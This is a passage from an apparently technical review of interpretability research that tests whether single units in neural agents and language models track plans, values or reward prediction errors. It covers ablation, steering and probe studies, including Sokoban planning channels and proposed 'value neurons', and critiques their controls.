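Newer tests have found more cases where selective units affect performance on the task they are selective for. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that deactivating 28 neurons in a language model, chosen because their estimated impact differed most between a task and random text, lowered performance by 17.8%. Deactivating 28 random neurons, or 28 with a high impact on all inputs, had almost no effect. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that deactivating neurons specific to certain music genres in an audio model affected genre classification more than deactivating random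 neurons. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their truth neurons because the neurons separated true from false statements so sharply.

These studies don't overturn the result of Morcos and colleagues, because they test groups of units or a few chosen units on the relevant task, not whether selectivity predicts overall importance. Han and colleagues and the 28-neuron study also selected neurons partly by their estimated effect on the output, so a large loss from removing them is less surprising. In an agent, a fair test would rank units by selectivity alone on some episodes, then measure the effect of removing them on other episodes, at the steps where the variable should affect the choice. Leavitt and Morcos recommend comparing this effect with that of removing a combination of units that tracks the same variable.

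### Abstract and episodic units in the Harlow task

AlKhamissi and colleagues used ablation to separate two classes of unit in the agent they studied before the Alchemy agent. This earlier agent played a simplified version of the Harlow task, in which an animal or agent must learn which of two objects brings a reward. The agent moved left or right around a ring of 16 cells. In each trial, it first had to centre a cross in its view (fixation), and then two objects appeared. Choosing one earned +1 and the other −1, and the rewarded object stayed the same for all six trials of an episode.

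The same pair of objects could return in a later episode, along with a context code that identified the pair. The agent saved its LSTM memory at the end of each episode and retrieved it when the code reappeared. The term rₜ · tanh(mₜ) was added to the usual update of the cell state c, where the additional gate r controlled how much of the retrieved memory m entered each unit.

During training, this gate settled at a nearly constant value for each unit. AlKhamissi and colleagues analysed the best 30 of 50 trained networks, each with 256 LSTM units. The gate was at least 0.9 in about 25% of units, letting in almost all of the retrieved value, and below 0.1 in about 30%. They called units with open gates "episodic" and those with closed gates "abstract".

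They then set groups of units in c to zero. Removing the units with gates above 0.9 lowered performance on the first trial of a familiar task by 30%. The time the agent took to fixate stayed largely stable until they had removed nearly all the units. Fixation slowed when they removed the units with closed gates first, which suggests that those units help with the part of the task that is the same in every episode.

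Measuring a second behaviour gives stronger evidence than a general loss of reward would, but the effects of removing the two kinds of unit are not fully separate. Removing the abstract units also gradually lowered first-trial performance, and AlKhamissi and colleagues report no comparison with removing equal numbers of random units. The result for the episodic units also follows partly from the design, because retrieved memory can enter the LSTM only through open gates. It is more informative that training concentrated this role in about a quarter of the units.

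Setting c to zero removes everything a unit holds, including anything learned in the current episode. A narrower test would set only the retrieval gate r to zero. If first-trial performance on familiar tasks fell by the same amount while later trials and unfamiliar tasks were unaffected, the loss would clearly come from the retrieved memory.

### Unit–action correlations in a control agent

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, studied an agent with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units on three control tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum on a fixed pivot, and balancing a pole on a cart. They zeroed blocks of neighbouring units covering 5% to 90% of a layer, then correlated each remaining unit's activation with the agent's action over the episode.

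On both cart tasks, ablations that left stronger or more varied correlations generally led to lower returns. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 100 to 119 in the cart swing-up task, the correlations became much more distinct and the agent failed. In one exception, removing units 270 to 289 also caused failure but left the correlations weak. On the pendulum task, by contrast, more distinct correlations went with higher returns, and some ablated agents outperformed the intact agent.

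Meyes and colleagues suggest that controlling a cart requires small contributions from many units, while swinging up a pendulum requires more specialised units. But they calculated the correlations from the damaged agent's own episodes. An agent that has dropped the pole encounters different states and takes different actions, so the failure could have caused the change in correlations rather than resulted from it. Feeding the intact agent's recorded observations into each damaged network would remove this problem.

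The study also provides little evidence about individual units, because it always removed at least 5% of a layer. The order of units in these layers is arbitrary, so each block is effectively a random group. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally did no harm, so a single unit there could contribute to the action even if removing it had no visible effect on return. To test whether action-selective units matter, an analyst would rank them by their correlation with the action in the intact agent, remove them in that order, and compare the change in action with the change after removing the same number of random units.

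## Units that hold the plan in a Sokoban-playing network

Most of the studies described so far made only one or two of the checks that a claim about a unit needs. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made most of these checks on a single network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They labelled its channels by hand, measured how well the channels predicted later moves, cleared their memory, and steered the agent by changing their activations. They then used the labels to interpret part of the network's weights.

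### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this work have 8 × 8 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it has no latent state to infer, but it must plan a sequence of future moves. A unit that tracks this plan is a kind of action unit, though the action may be dozens of steps away.

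Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They gave the network no model of the game and no planning procedure, yet after reinforcement learning it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. It also solved more levels when it had extra time steps before its first move. These results suggest planning but don't show where in the network a plan might be.

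The DRC(3,3) version has three convolutional LSTM layers of 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times per move. An MLP then turns the last layer's output into the policy and the value estimate. On the full 10 × 10 board, including the outer walls, the three layers' outputs h contain 9,600 units. These units belong to 96 channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues labelled.

The network needs memory even though it sees the whole board, because it builds its plan over several steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box. Giving the agent six idle steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early circles, so it probably walks in them to gain computing time.

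Most of this memory passes through h. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the memory vector c with its mean at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level.

### Labels for 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel while the agent played and sorted the channels into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation on a square indicates |
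|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at the agent's own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, marked across the whole board |
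| Objects | 8 | A target, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". If the agent plans to push a box three squares right and then two down, a box-right channel is active on the first three squares of the route and a box-down channel on the next two. The plan is therefore a kind of map that marks each square on the route with the direction of the next push.

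Scoring channels automatically could mislead an analyst, because many channels are shifted by one or two squares relative to the board and some mark a planned move with a negative activation. Taufeeque and colleagues found each shift by trying every offset of up to two squares and keeping the one that fitted best.

This kind of map has a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. If one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, a long-term channel stores the "down" in advance. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first box has moved, and then the "down" channel becomes active.

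Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by measuring how well each channel predicted moves different numbers of steps ahead. The short-term box channels had an AUC above 0.95 for moves up to 10 steps ahead. The long-term channels came close to or exceeded that level for later moves, up to about 50 steps ahead.

AUC can mislead for rare events such as pushes. Suppose the agent will push a box right from one of the 64 squares, and the channel's activations are normally distributed with equal spread on push and non-push squares. With an AUC of 0.95 and a threshold midway between the two means, the channel would mark about nine wrong squares for every right one.

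In a second, more informative test of what the channels track, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict each channel's activation from 17 features, five describing what was currently on the square and twelve describing future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.66 with all 17 features but only 0.21 with the five current ones. For object channels, the figures were 0.77 and 0.71, which fits the labels, since object channels should depend mainly on the current board. The unlabelled channels scored 0.40 and 0.16, so they too carry some information about future moves.

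### Clearing the memory and steering the agent

To find out which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the memory of groups of channels. They did this by running the network on the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory, and copying the resulting activations into those channels.

Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this difference could come from the larger number of channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

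The test measures a channel's stored information rather than its overall importance. The agent's choice of move depends on the eight next-action channels, but they are among the 37 whose memory could be cleared with little damage, because the network recomputes them at every step.

To test steering, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 steps of play and used the labels to change the activations in one group of channels, aiming to make the agent take a different action. The last column gives their 2024 results for steering with linear probes.

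| Channels changed | Success with channels | Success with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% | – |
| Next action, local | 98.9% | – |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% | – |
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for next-action channels are unsurprising, because the MLP that chooses the move relies on the pooled next-action channels. The score for box-movement channels is better evidence that the plan affects behaviour, because these channels are further from the output. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels scored lower because the test included steps when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the action only when it is not.

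A case counted as a success if the agent could be steered in at least one of the alternative directions, so the scores are higher than the success rate for individual attempts. In the 2024 study, the box probe changed the direction of a push in 49.3% of individual attempts, and at least one direction worked in 82.5% of cases. Three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. The 86.3% score for box-movement channels may therefore mean that only about half of individual attempts worked.

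Allowing several directions is reasonable, however, because the network tends not to make pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall, even when instructed to. Some failures therefore occur because the instructed move was a bad one.

### Comparison with linear probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a separately trained DRC(3,3) agent without labelling any channels. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it, or that no box would be. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer's memory vector c.

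The probes were scored with F1, which is high only if a probe detects most of the pushes with few false positives. In the second layer, F1 was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, compared with at most 0.31 for probes that used the raw contents of the square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved the network probes only slightly, so most of the information about a square's next push is stored at that square.

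Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes given the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. An analyst who looked only for units that predict "the action in five steps" might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

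To test whether the agent uses its plan, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. This happened in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent to walk, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. With random vectors of similar size, 4% to 34% of attempts succeeded.

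Changing the agent's own planned path worked very well in the walking levels, but much less well in the tests by Taufeeque and colleagues. The difference supports their explanation for the 53.2%, because in the walking levels the agent chooses its route while it isn't pushing anything, which is when agent-movement channels should matter.

Bush and colleagues changed the route that the agent followed through a whole level, while Taufeeque and colleagues' steering scores for channels measured only changes to a single action.

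Steering with labelled channels worked at least as well as steering with probes, likely for two reasons. The network only needs to represent four directions and "no push" at each square, so a layer with 32 channels has room for separate channels for each direction. The LSTM's gates also act on each channel separately, which makes it easy for the network to keep or suppress one direction at a time.

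A probe may rely on channels that don't affect the action. In the 2024 study, a probe for which target the agent would fill next had an F1 of 0.54, but steering with it worked in only 4.6% of individual attempts. Probes for movement also combine short-term and long-term channels, although only the short-term ones should affect the next move.

The advantage for box movement is small, and the margins of error around 86.3% and 82.5% overlap. The probe tests also used hard levels, while the channel tests apparently used medium ones. The gap for agent movement is too large to dismiss on these grounds. But the channel scores are for groups of channels, with an average of five per direction for box movement, so they don't show that any single channel is necessary.

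### From labels to weights

Each channel connects to another through a kernel, a small grid of weights. A kernel between two unlabelled channels is hard to interpret. Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew that a channel meant "push right from here", they could study how its kernels affected a plan.

The network starts its plan from the picture of the board. Some kernels activate a box-right channel on squares to the right of a box, which starts a path forwards from the box. Others activate such a channel on squares to the left of a target, which starts a path backwards from the target. These kernels explain how plans grow from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had seen in the output of their probes.

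Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, lengthen these paths. If R(x) is the activation of a box-right channel at column x, its next input is, in simplified form,

w₁R(x − 1) + w₂R(x + 1) + vT(x) − B(x)

The first term extends a path forwards from the square to the left, and the second extends it backwards from the square to the right. T(x) is the activation of channels for other directions where the path could turn. The weight v is smaller than w₁ and w₂, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. B(x) is the stopping signal, which comes from walls, boxes and targets.

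The extension kernels can also remove a path that leads nowhere. When a path reaches a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path. In one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations near a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, at steps where the activation at a planned square fell by more than half and a neighbouring square had a negative activation. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative activations in short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between routes.

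That choice depends on kernels through which short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so that only the strongest direction stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The suppression was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion steps, so it was learned rather than built into the architecture.

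Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path's activation to a value function, because this strength determines which path survives. But it does not measure expected reward in the usual sense. In one test, they started the network with two partial paths, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one, although each extra step reduces the reward. In their 2024 study, they had also used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value and found none. Activation strength is better described as a signal for selecting a path, which usually favours short routes because they connect first.

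The most demanding test of this account used boards larger than any in training. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares. Its path activations faded with distance, which suggested that the extension kernels were too weak for long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Multiplying by 1.4 could make the activations chaotic. The improvement is strong evidence for the account because scaling the weights identified in the account worked better than scaling all the weights.

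The clear pattern appears when Taufeeque and colleagues average over many kernels, but most individual kernels do not show it.

### Other networks

Labelling by hand involves judgement, and some descriptions in the researchers' list end in question marks. To check other networks, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program that labels a channel if its AUC for some kind of movement exceeds 0.95. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 of 0.74.

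The program found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of four networks trained with other random seeds, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and most had the same suppression between directions. The original network is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but the memory-clearing and steering results come only from that network.

The architecture also makes this search unusually easy. Because all squares share the same weights, one label covers 100 units, and the analyst can test it all over the board at every step. A unit's position shows which square it refers to. An ordinary LSTM's units have no positions, so the network would have to represent "push right from this square" in some other way, perhaps with no single unit for each direction. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without memory and in an agent that plays a version of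 Pac-Man, but both networks are convolutional too.

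## Value and reward-error neurons in language models

Researchers can also treat a language model as an agent that acts only by writing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) took this approach and looked for units that track value and reward prediction error while a model works through a problem. They report finding both and call them value neurons and dopamine neurons, after brain cells with similar roles.

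### A written answer as an episode

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will get the question right if it continues from there. If a model correctly completes a half-written solution in 7 of 10 attempts, the value of that partial solution is about 0.7.

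To explain why a model might contain this information, Xu and colleagues use a formula for an ideal agent that seeks reward while keeping its choices somewhat random:

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π is the policy, Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and τ sets how random the choices are. A capable policy must therefore reflect something about value, but at any one state it depends only on the difference between each action's Q and the state's value V. Adding the same constant to Q for every action raises V by that constant and leaves the policy unchanged. The formula thus gives more reason to expect a signal for changes in value than a signal for value itself, and Xu and colleagues present it as motivation rather than proof.

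Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream. They argue that a few coordinates could be enough, because one number, the probability of a correct answer, captures everything in the activations that helps to predict correctness. That is true, but a network could also store this number as a weighted sum over thousands of coordinates.

### The value probe

For each layer, Xu and colleagues trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units to predict value from all the coordinates. They used temporal-difference learning, which fits each prediction to the next one instead of directly to the final result:

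δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer, and δ = r − V at the end

Training reduces the squared errors. If the probe predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it, the error is about 0.2, because the discount factor γ is 0.99999. Training compares the last prediction with the actual result, and over many updates the result also shapes the predictions at earlier steps.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by the total size of their weights into the probe's hidden layer and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They measured how well the probe could use the remaining coordinates to predict whether the model would answer correctly, before the model had written anything. The AUC stayed roughly level even with 99% of the coordinates removed. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, that leaves 36 of the residual stream's 3,584 coordinates. The pattern also appeared in Llama and Phi models,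 and on science, coding and instruction-following questions as well as mathematics.

A flat curve shows that this probe needs only a few coordinates, but not that the others lack the information. If many coordinates carry similar signals, 36 random ones might do almost as well. Training one probe on 36 random coordinates and another on the 99% that pruning removed would settle this, but Xu and colleagues describe neither. Small validation sets could also make a modest decline hard to detect. If the model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, an AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.06.

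The pruning test also scores the surviving coordinates together, using a nonlinear probe. A coordinate could be useful only in combination with others, so being in the top 1% doesn't mean that its activation rises and falls with value. Ranking by probe weights also has the other faults described earlier.

### The dopamine probe

Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs to find units that track prediction error. At every paragraph boundary, they had the model complete the answer several times and used the share of correct completions as the value. The prediction error for a paragraph is the change in that share. If 3 of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 8 of 10 are correct after it, the error is about +0.5.

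The second probe predicts this error from the paragraph's average activations. Xu and colleagues first rescaled each coordinate within each answer to remove differences in scale. They trained the probe only on paragraphs whose error exceeded 0.3 in absolute value.

Estimating value this way is noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5 at both boundaries and the model completes the answer ten times from each, the two estimates will differ by at least 0.4 about 12% of the time by chance. This noise may help explain the modest correlation between predicted and estimated errors. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.28 with the 0.3 cut-off and between 0.15 and 0.27 with the other cut-offs tested.

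The evidence for a single unit comes mainly from coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model. On one problem that the model seemed unlikely to solve, the unit's activation rose sharply when the model derived a key result and again when it computed the final answer. On another, the activation fell when the model made a mistake after a good start. When Xu and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of mathematics problems, the unit again ranked among the top 50 in its layer.

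These plots show a few chosen problems, and a unit that responds to statements of results could produce the same peaks. The second peak in the first problem is a reason to doubt that the unit signals prediction error. By then the model had derived the key result and the reasoning was going steadily, so a correct final answer should have been less surprising. A better test would compare the unit's response to a correct final step on problems where success was already almost certain and on problems where it was not. A prediction-error unit should respond much less when success was almost certain.

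### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The intact model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained by reinforcement learning, scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
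| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The next-token column is for coordinates selected the same way from a probe trained to predict the next token. Wanda is a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but if they hold only a value estimate, it is hard to explain why ablating them reduces accuracy to 1.2%. In many reinforcement-learning agents, the policy doesn't use the value output, so a researcher can delete it after training without changing the agent's actions. A language model might use an estimate of success to decide when to check its work or try another method, and losing that estimate should reduce accuracy somewhat. A drop this large suggests that the ablation also removed something the model needs for ordinary computation.

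To test whether the effect is specific to reward, Xu and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall, using the value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

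Answer length could produce much of this difference. If the ablation added a 0.14% chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer, the model would lose about half of its correct answers over 500 tokens, enough to take MATH500 accuracy from 75% to 37%. Over a ten-token factual answer, it would lose about 1.4% of them. Long tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying or translating a passage, would help separate general damage from damage to reasoning.

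Even an effect confined to reasoning would not be evidence that the coordinates selected by the value probe encode reward, because they could simply be reasoning units. Using 46 tasks, Han and colleagues showed that neurons can be specific to a domain without any connection to value. In one 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the activations of neurons selected for language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and by 0.4 points on others.

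Xu and colleagues also report that value neurons affect dopamine neurons. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517 moved, whereas zeroing a random 20% changed little. But zeroing the value neurons may damage the model more, which would disturb many later units, including ones unrelated to reward. The analyst would need to show that coordinate 1517 changes more than other units. If coordinate 1517 was among the 20%, zeroing it in an early layer would also directly change its value in later ones, because each layer adds to the same residual stream.

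### Very large coordinates

Xu and colleagues name two confounds that their interventions do not rule out. The selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and a probe trained on different sampled answers might select different coordinates.

Caples and Neuhaus report that residual-stream coordinates vary widely in scale, although the mathematics of the transformer gives no reason for one to be larger than another. Researchers at Anthropic have hypothesized that Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each parameter, causes this variation. The most extreme activations can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, and some barely change with the text.

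Zeroing a coordinate like this affects all the others, because the network rescales the residual stream before each attention step and each MLP. In the Qwen models, it divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all. If 3,583 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 300, the root mean square is about 5.1. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the root mean square to about 1, so the next layer receives every other coordinate at about 5.1 times its usual size. The model could therefore fail even if the large coordinate carried no information about the question.

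The value probe could select such coordinates for reasons unrelated to value. Xu and colleagues rescaled the activations for the dopamine probe but don't describe doing so for the value probe. A coordinate with a large, nearly constant activation can act as a fixed offset in the probe and receive substantial weights even if it doesn't vary with success.

Some of their results count against this explanation. The next-token probe had the same architecture, yet its top 1% hardly overlapped with the value neurons, which suggests that the procedure doesn't simply select the largest coordinates. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues zeroed coordinates known for extreme activations, which left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations, lowered it to 65.8%, and zeroing value neurons lowered it to 37.0%.

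The largest coordinates therefore probably don't explain the whole loss in layer 2. But Xu and colleagues don't describe matching these sets to the value neurons in number or size, and they ran the comparison only in layer 2, although the loss was much greater in layers 3 and 5.

A control matched for size would settle the question. For each value neuron, the analyst would pick another coordinate in the same layer with a similar average absolute activation, then check that zeroing the matched set changes the length of the residual-stream vector about as much as zeroing the value neurons does. Repeating this with many matched sets would show how much accuracy normally falls when that much activation is removed. If some value neurons have activations too large to match, the analyst can leave them intact and test whether zeroing the rest still reduces accuracy. Holding the value neurons at their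 mean activations instead of zeroing them would separate the effect of their variation from the effect of their usual level.

Size can also be part of how a network represents confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which have little direct effect on the scores of particular tokens. These neurons change the size of the residual stream, and the final rescaling then lowers all the scores together, which makes the model less certain of its next token. A unit that affects behaviour through size could therefore be connected to confidence, and the matched control would show whether its effect differs from that of any other change of the same size.

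A large loss of accuracy after removing a unit also does not identify what the unit tracks. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied a very small group of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. These neurons help the network distinguish similar inputs, and the input pairs they separate often involve grammatical tokens.

### Expected success or difficult questions

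Before the model starts writing, the value of its state is its chance of answering correctly, or in other words, how easy the question is for that model. A probe tested at this point can use only features of the question. Xu and colleagues chose temporal-difference learning partly to keep the probe from relying on fixed features of a question, but their main pruning test can't show whether the probe avoids them.

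One such feature is length, since longer questions tend to be harder. Averaged across models, the value neurons predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone, though question length did better on one model. Xu and colleagues also trained the probe on MATH500 and applied it to GSM8K without retraining, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Predictor of a correct answer | AUC on GSM8K |
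|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.692 |
| Question length | 0.661 |
| Linear direction fitted to all coordinates | 0.641 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.640 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.570 |

The value neurons performed best, but were only 0.03 ahead of a predictor that needs no access to the model. Their lead over the linear direction was larger, but that comparison changes both the coordinates and the type of probe. The larger lead may come from a nonlinear probe extracting more from the same activations.

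The coordinates in the main tests also come from layers 2 to 4, near the start of the network. A model has done little computation on a problem at that depth, so the prediction seems more likely to depend on features such as length, topic and notation than on progress towards a solution.

Xu and colleagues got a higher AUC, mostly above 0.8, when they applied the probe to finished answers. Question difficulty could still account for much of this. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A unit that only distinguishes easy from hard questions would have an AUC of 0.81 for correctness, although it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

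To separate value from difficulty, the analyst can sample many answers to each question, calculate the AUC within each question, and average the results. A unit that tracks only difficulty would score 0.5. At intermediate steps, the analyst could compare partial answers to the same question that the model completes correctly at different rates.

The dopamine probe provides better evidence on this point because it predicts a change within one answer, so the question's difficulty largely cancels out. Xu and colleagues used it to score reasoning steps and guide the model's search for an answer. With a probe trained on MATH500, guided search solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 92.8% for an existing step-scoring method and 90.7% for random selection or ordinary decoding. Difficulty alone could not help to choose between steps for the same problem, so the activations seem to contain some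 information about a step's quality. The result doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

Xu and colleagues also compared value neurons in the base Qwen model with those in two versions further trained by reinforcement learning. About 44% of the top 1% in the base model were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So what the probe detects was partly present before the model received any reward for correct answers. This overlap fits the difficulty account well, because a network could learn to recognise hard questions from ordinary text prediction. It is also compatible with the size confound, since models with the same origin may share their large coordinates.

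### Neurons in reward models

A reward model is a language model trained to score responses, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. It produces a reward, whereas an agent has to predict its own, so some units near the reward model's output must covary with the score.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* examines 54 reward models. For each combination of six architectures and three random seeds, the researchers trained one model to prefer helpful responses, one to prefer harmless responses, and one to do both. They searched for neurons specific to each objective by selecting the 10% with the highest average activation on the relevant data. They also tried selecting the neurons whose activations differed most from those of the corresponding base model, but removing these had less effect.

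Zeroing the selected neurons in the harmless model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 percentage points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same in the helpful model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that neurons for one objective often suppress the other, but the accuracies on individual helpfulness tasks suggest a simpler explanation.

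| Task | Helpful model, intact | After zeroing | Harmless model, intact | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4% | 69.0% | 17.8% | 35.4% |
| MT-Bench, easy | 79.2% | 55.0% | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial neighbour | 23.5% | 31.1% | 74.3% | 62.3% |

In each task, the model picks the better of two responses, so random scores would give 50% accuracy. Zeroing moved the helpful model's accuracy closer to 50% on all 12 helpfulness tasks and the harmless model's closer on 11. Any damage that makes scores more random would have this effect. Such damage would raise accuracy wherever the intact model did worse than chance, even if no neuron suppressed an objective.

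Nearly half of the selected neurons were common to both objectives. These shared neurons made up just under 5% of the network, compared with the 1% expected if the two selections were unrelated. Selecting neurons by average activation could also produce this overlap, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would be selected for both objectives. As with the value neurons, the method needs a control for activation size.

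A further experiment gives better evidence about the shared neurons. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from either the helpful or the harmless model, and the two replacements pushed its behaviour in opposite directions. General damage to the model would probably not do that. However, the result applies to a large group of neurons and does not identify a reward unit.

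### Replication and other reward signals

Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the intervention results, but they don't report what it found. In the abstract, they claim causal evidence that value neurons encode reward-related information. When they describe the interventions, however, they call the evidence preliminary and say that the neurons "might be" related to reward.

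Studies of other behaviours show why the stability of the selected units needs testing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines a claim that a few neurons predict when a language model will make things up. Across two models and three sets of questions, the selected neurons came from highly correlated clusters and were only moderately stable when the data were resampled. No neuron was predictive everywhere, although one in layer 16 recurred across datasets and models. When neurons carry similar information, a probe may choose among them largely by chance.

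Unstable neuron rankings can still lead to useful interventions. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to repetition loops. Rankings from different recordings of the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.06 in one model and 0.12 in another. The researchers therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidates, and relied on matched controls and new text to decide which edits worked. Xu and colleagues could check the stability of value neurons by training probes on separate sets of sampled answers to the same questions and comparing the top 1% of neurons from each probe.

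In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for reward signals in Llama 3 70B on three reinforcement-learning tasks that it had to learn from its prompt. They analysed learned combinations of coordinates rather than single coordinates. Rewards are easier to control in tasks like these, and an analyst can calculate the prediction error from the rewards in the prompt instead of estimating it from repeated completions.

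*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews claims that language models have internal states resembling pleasure and pain. In one study, Ren and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which of two conversations a model would say had made it happier. The probes were right 82.9% of the time, close to the 84.6% achieved by a model fitted directly to the choices. Williams argues that such findings don't adequately distinguish a state like pleasure from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. An analyst who finds a supposed reward unit in a conversational model has to make the same distinctions.

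A maze experiment that Williams also reviews avoids some of this ambiguity. A group that includes the philosopher David Chalmers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to move through a grid of emojis, using only text. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and the third a small deduction per step. Andy, one of the researchers, writes in a summary that they wanted to study reward without the associations that words such as "insecure code" already have. The group reports a direction in the activations rather than a single unit, but the design would suit a single-unit study because the analyst knows the exact reward for each emoji. The analyst can also train a second model with the good and bad emojis swapped, to distinguish a unit that tracks reward from one that only recognises a symbol.

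## When the variable is spread over many units

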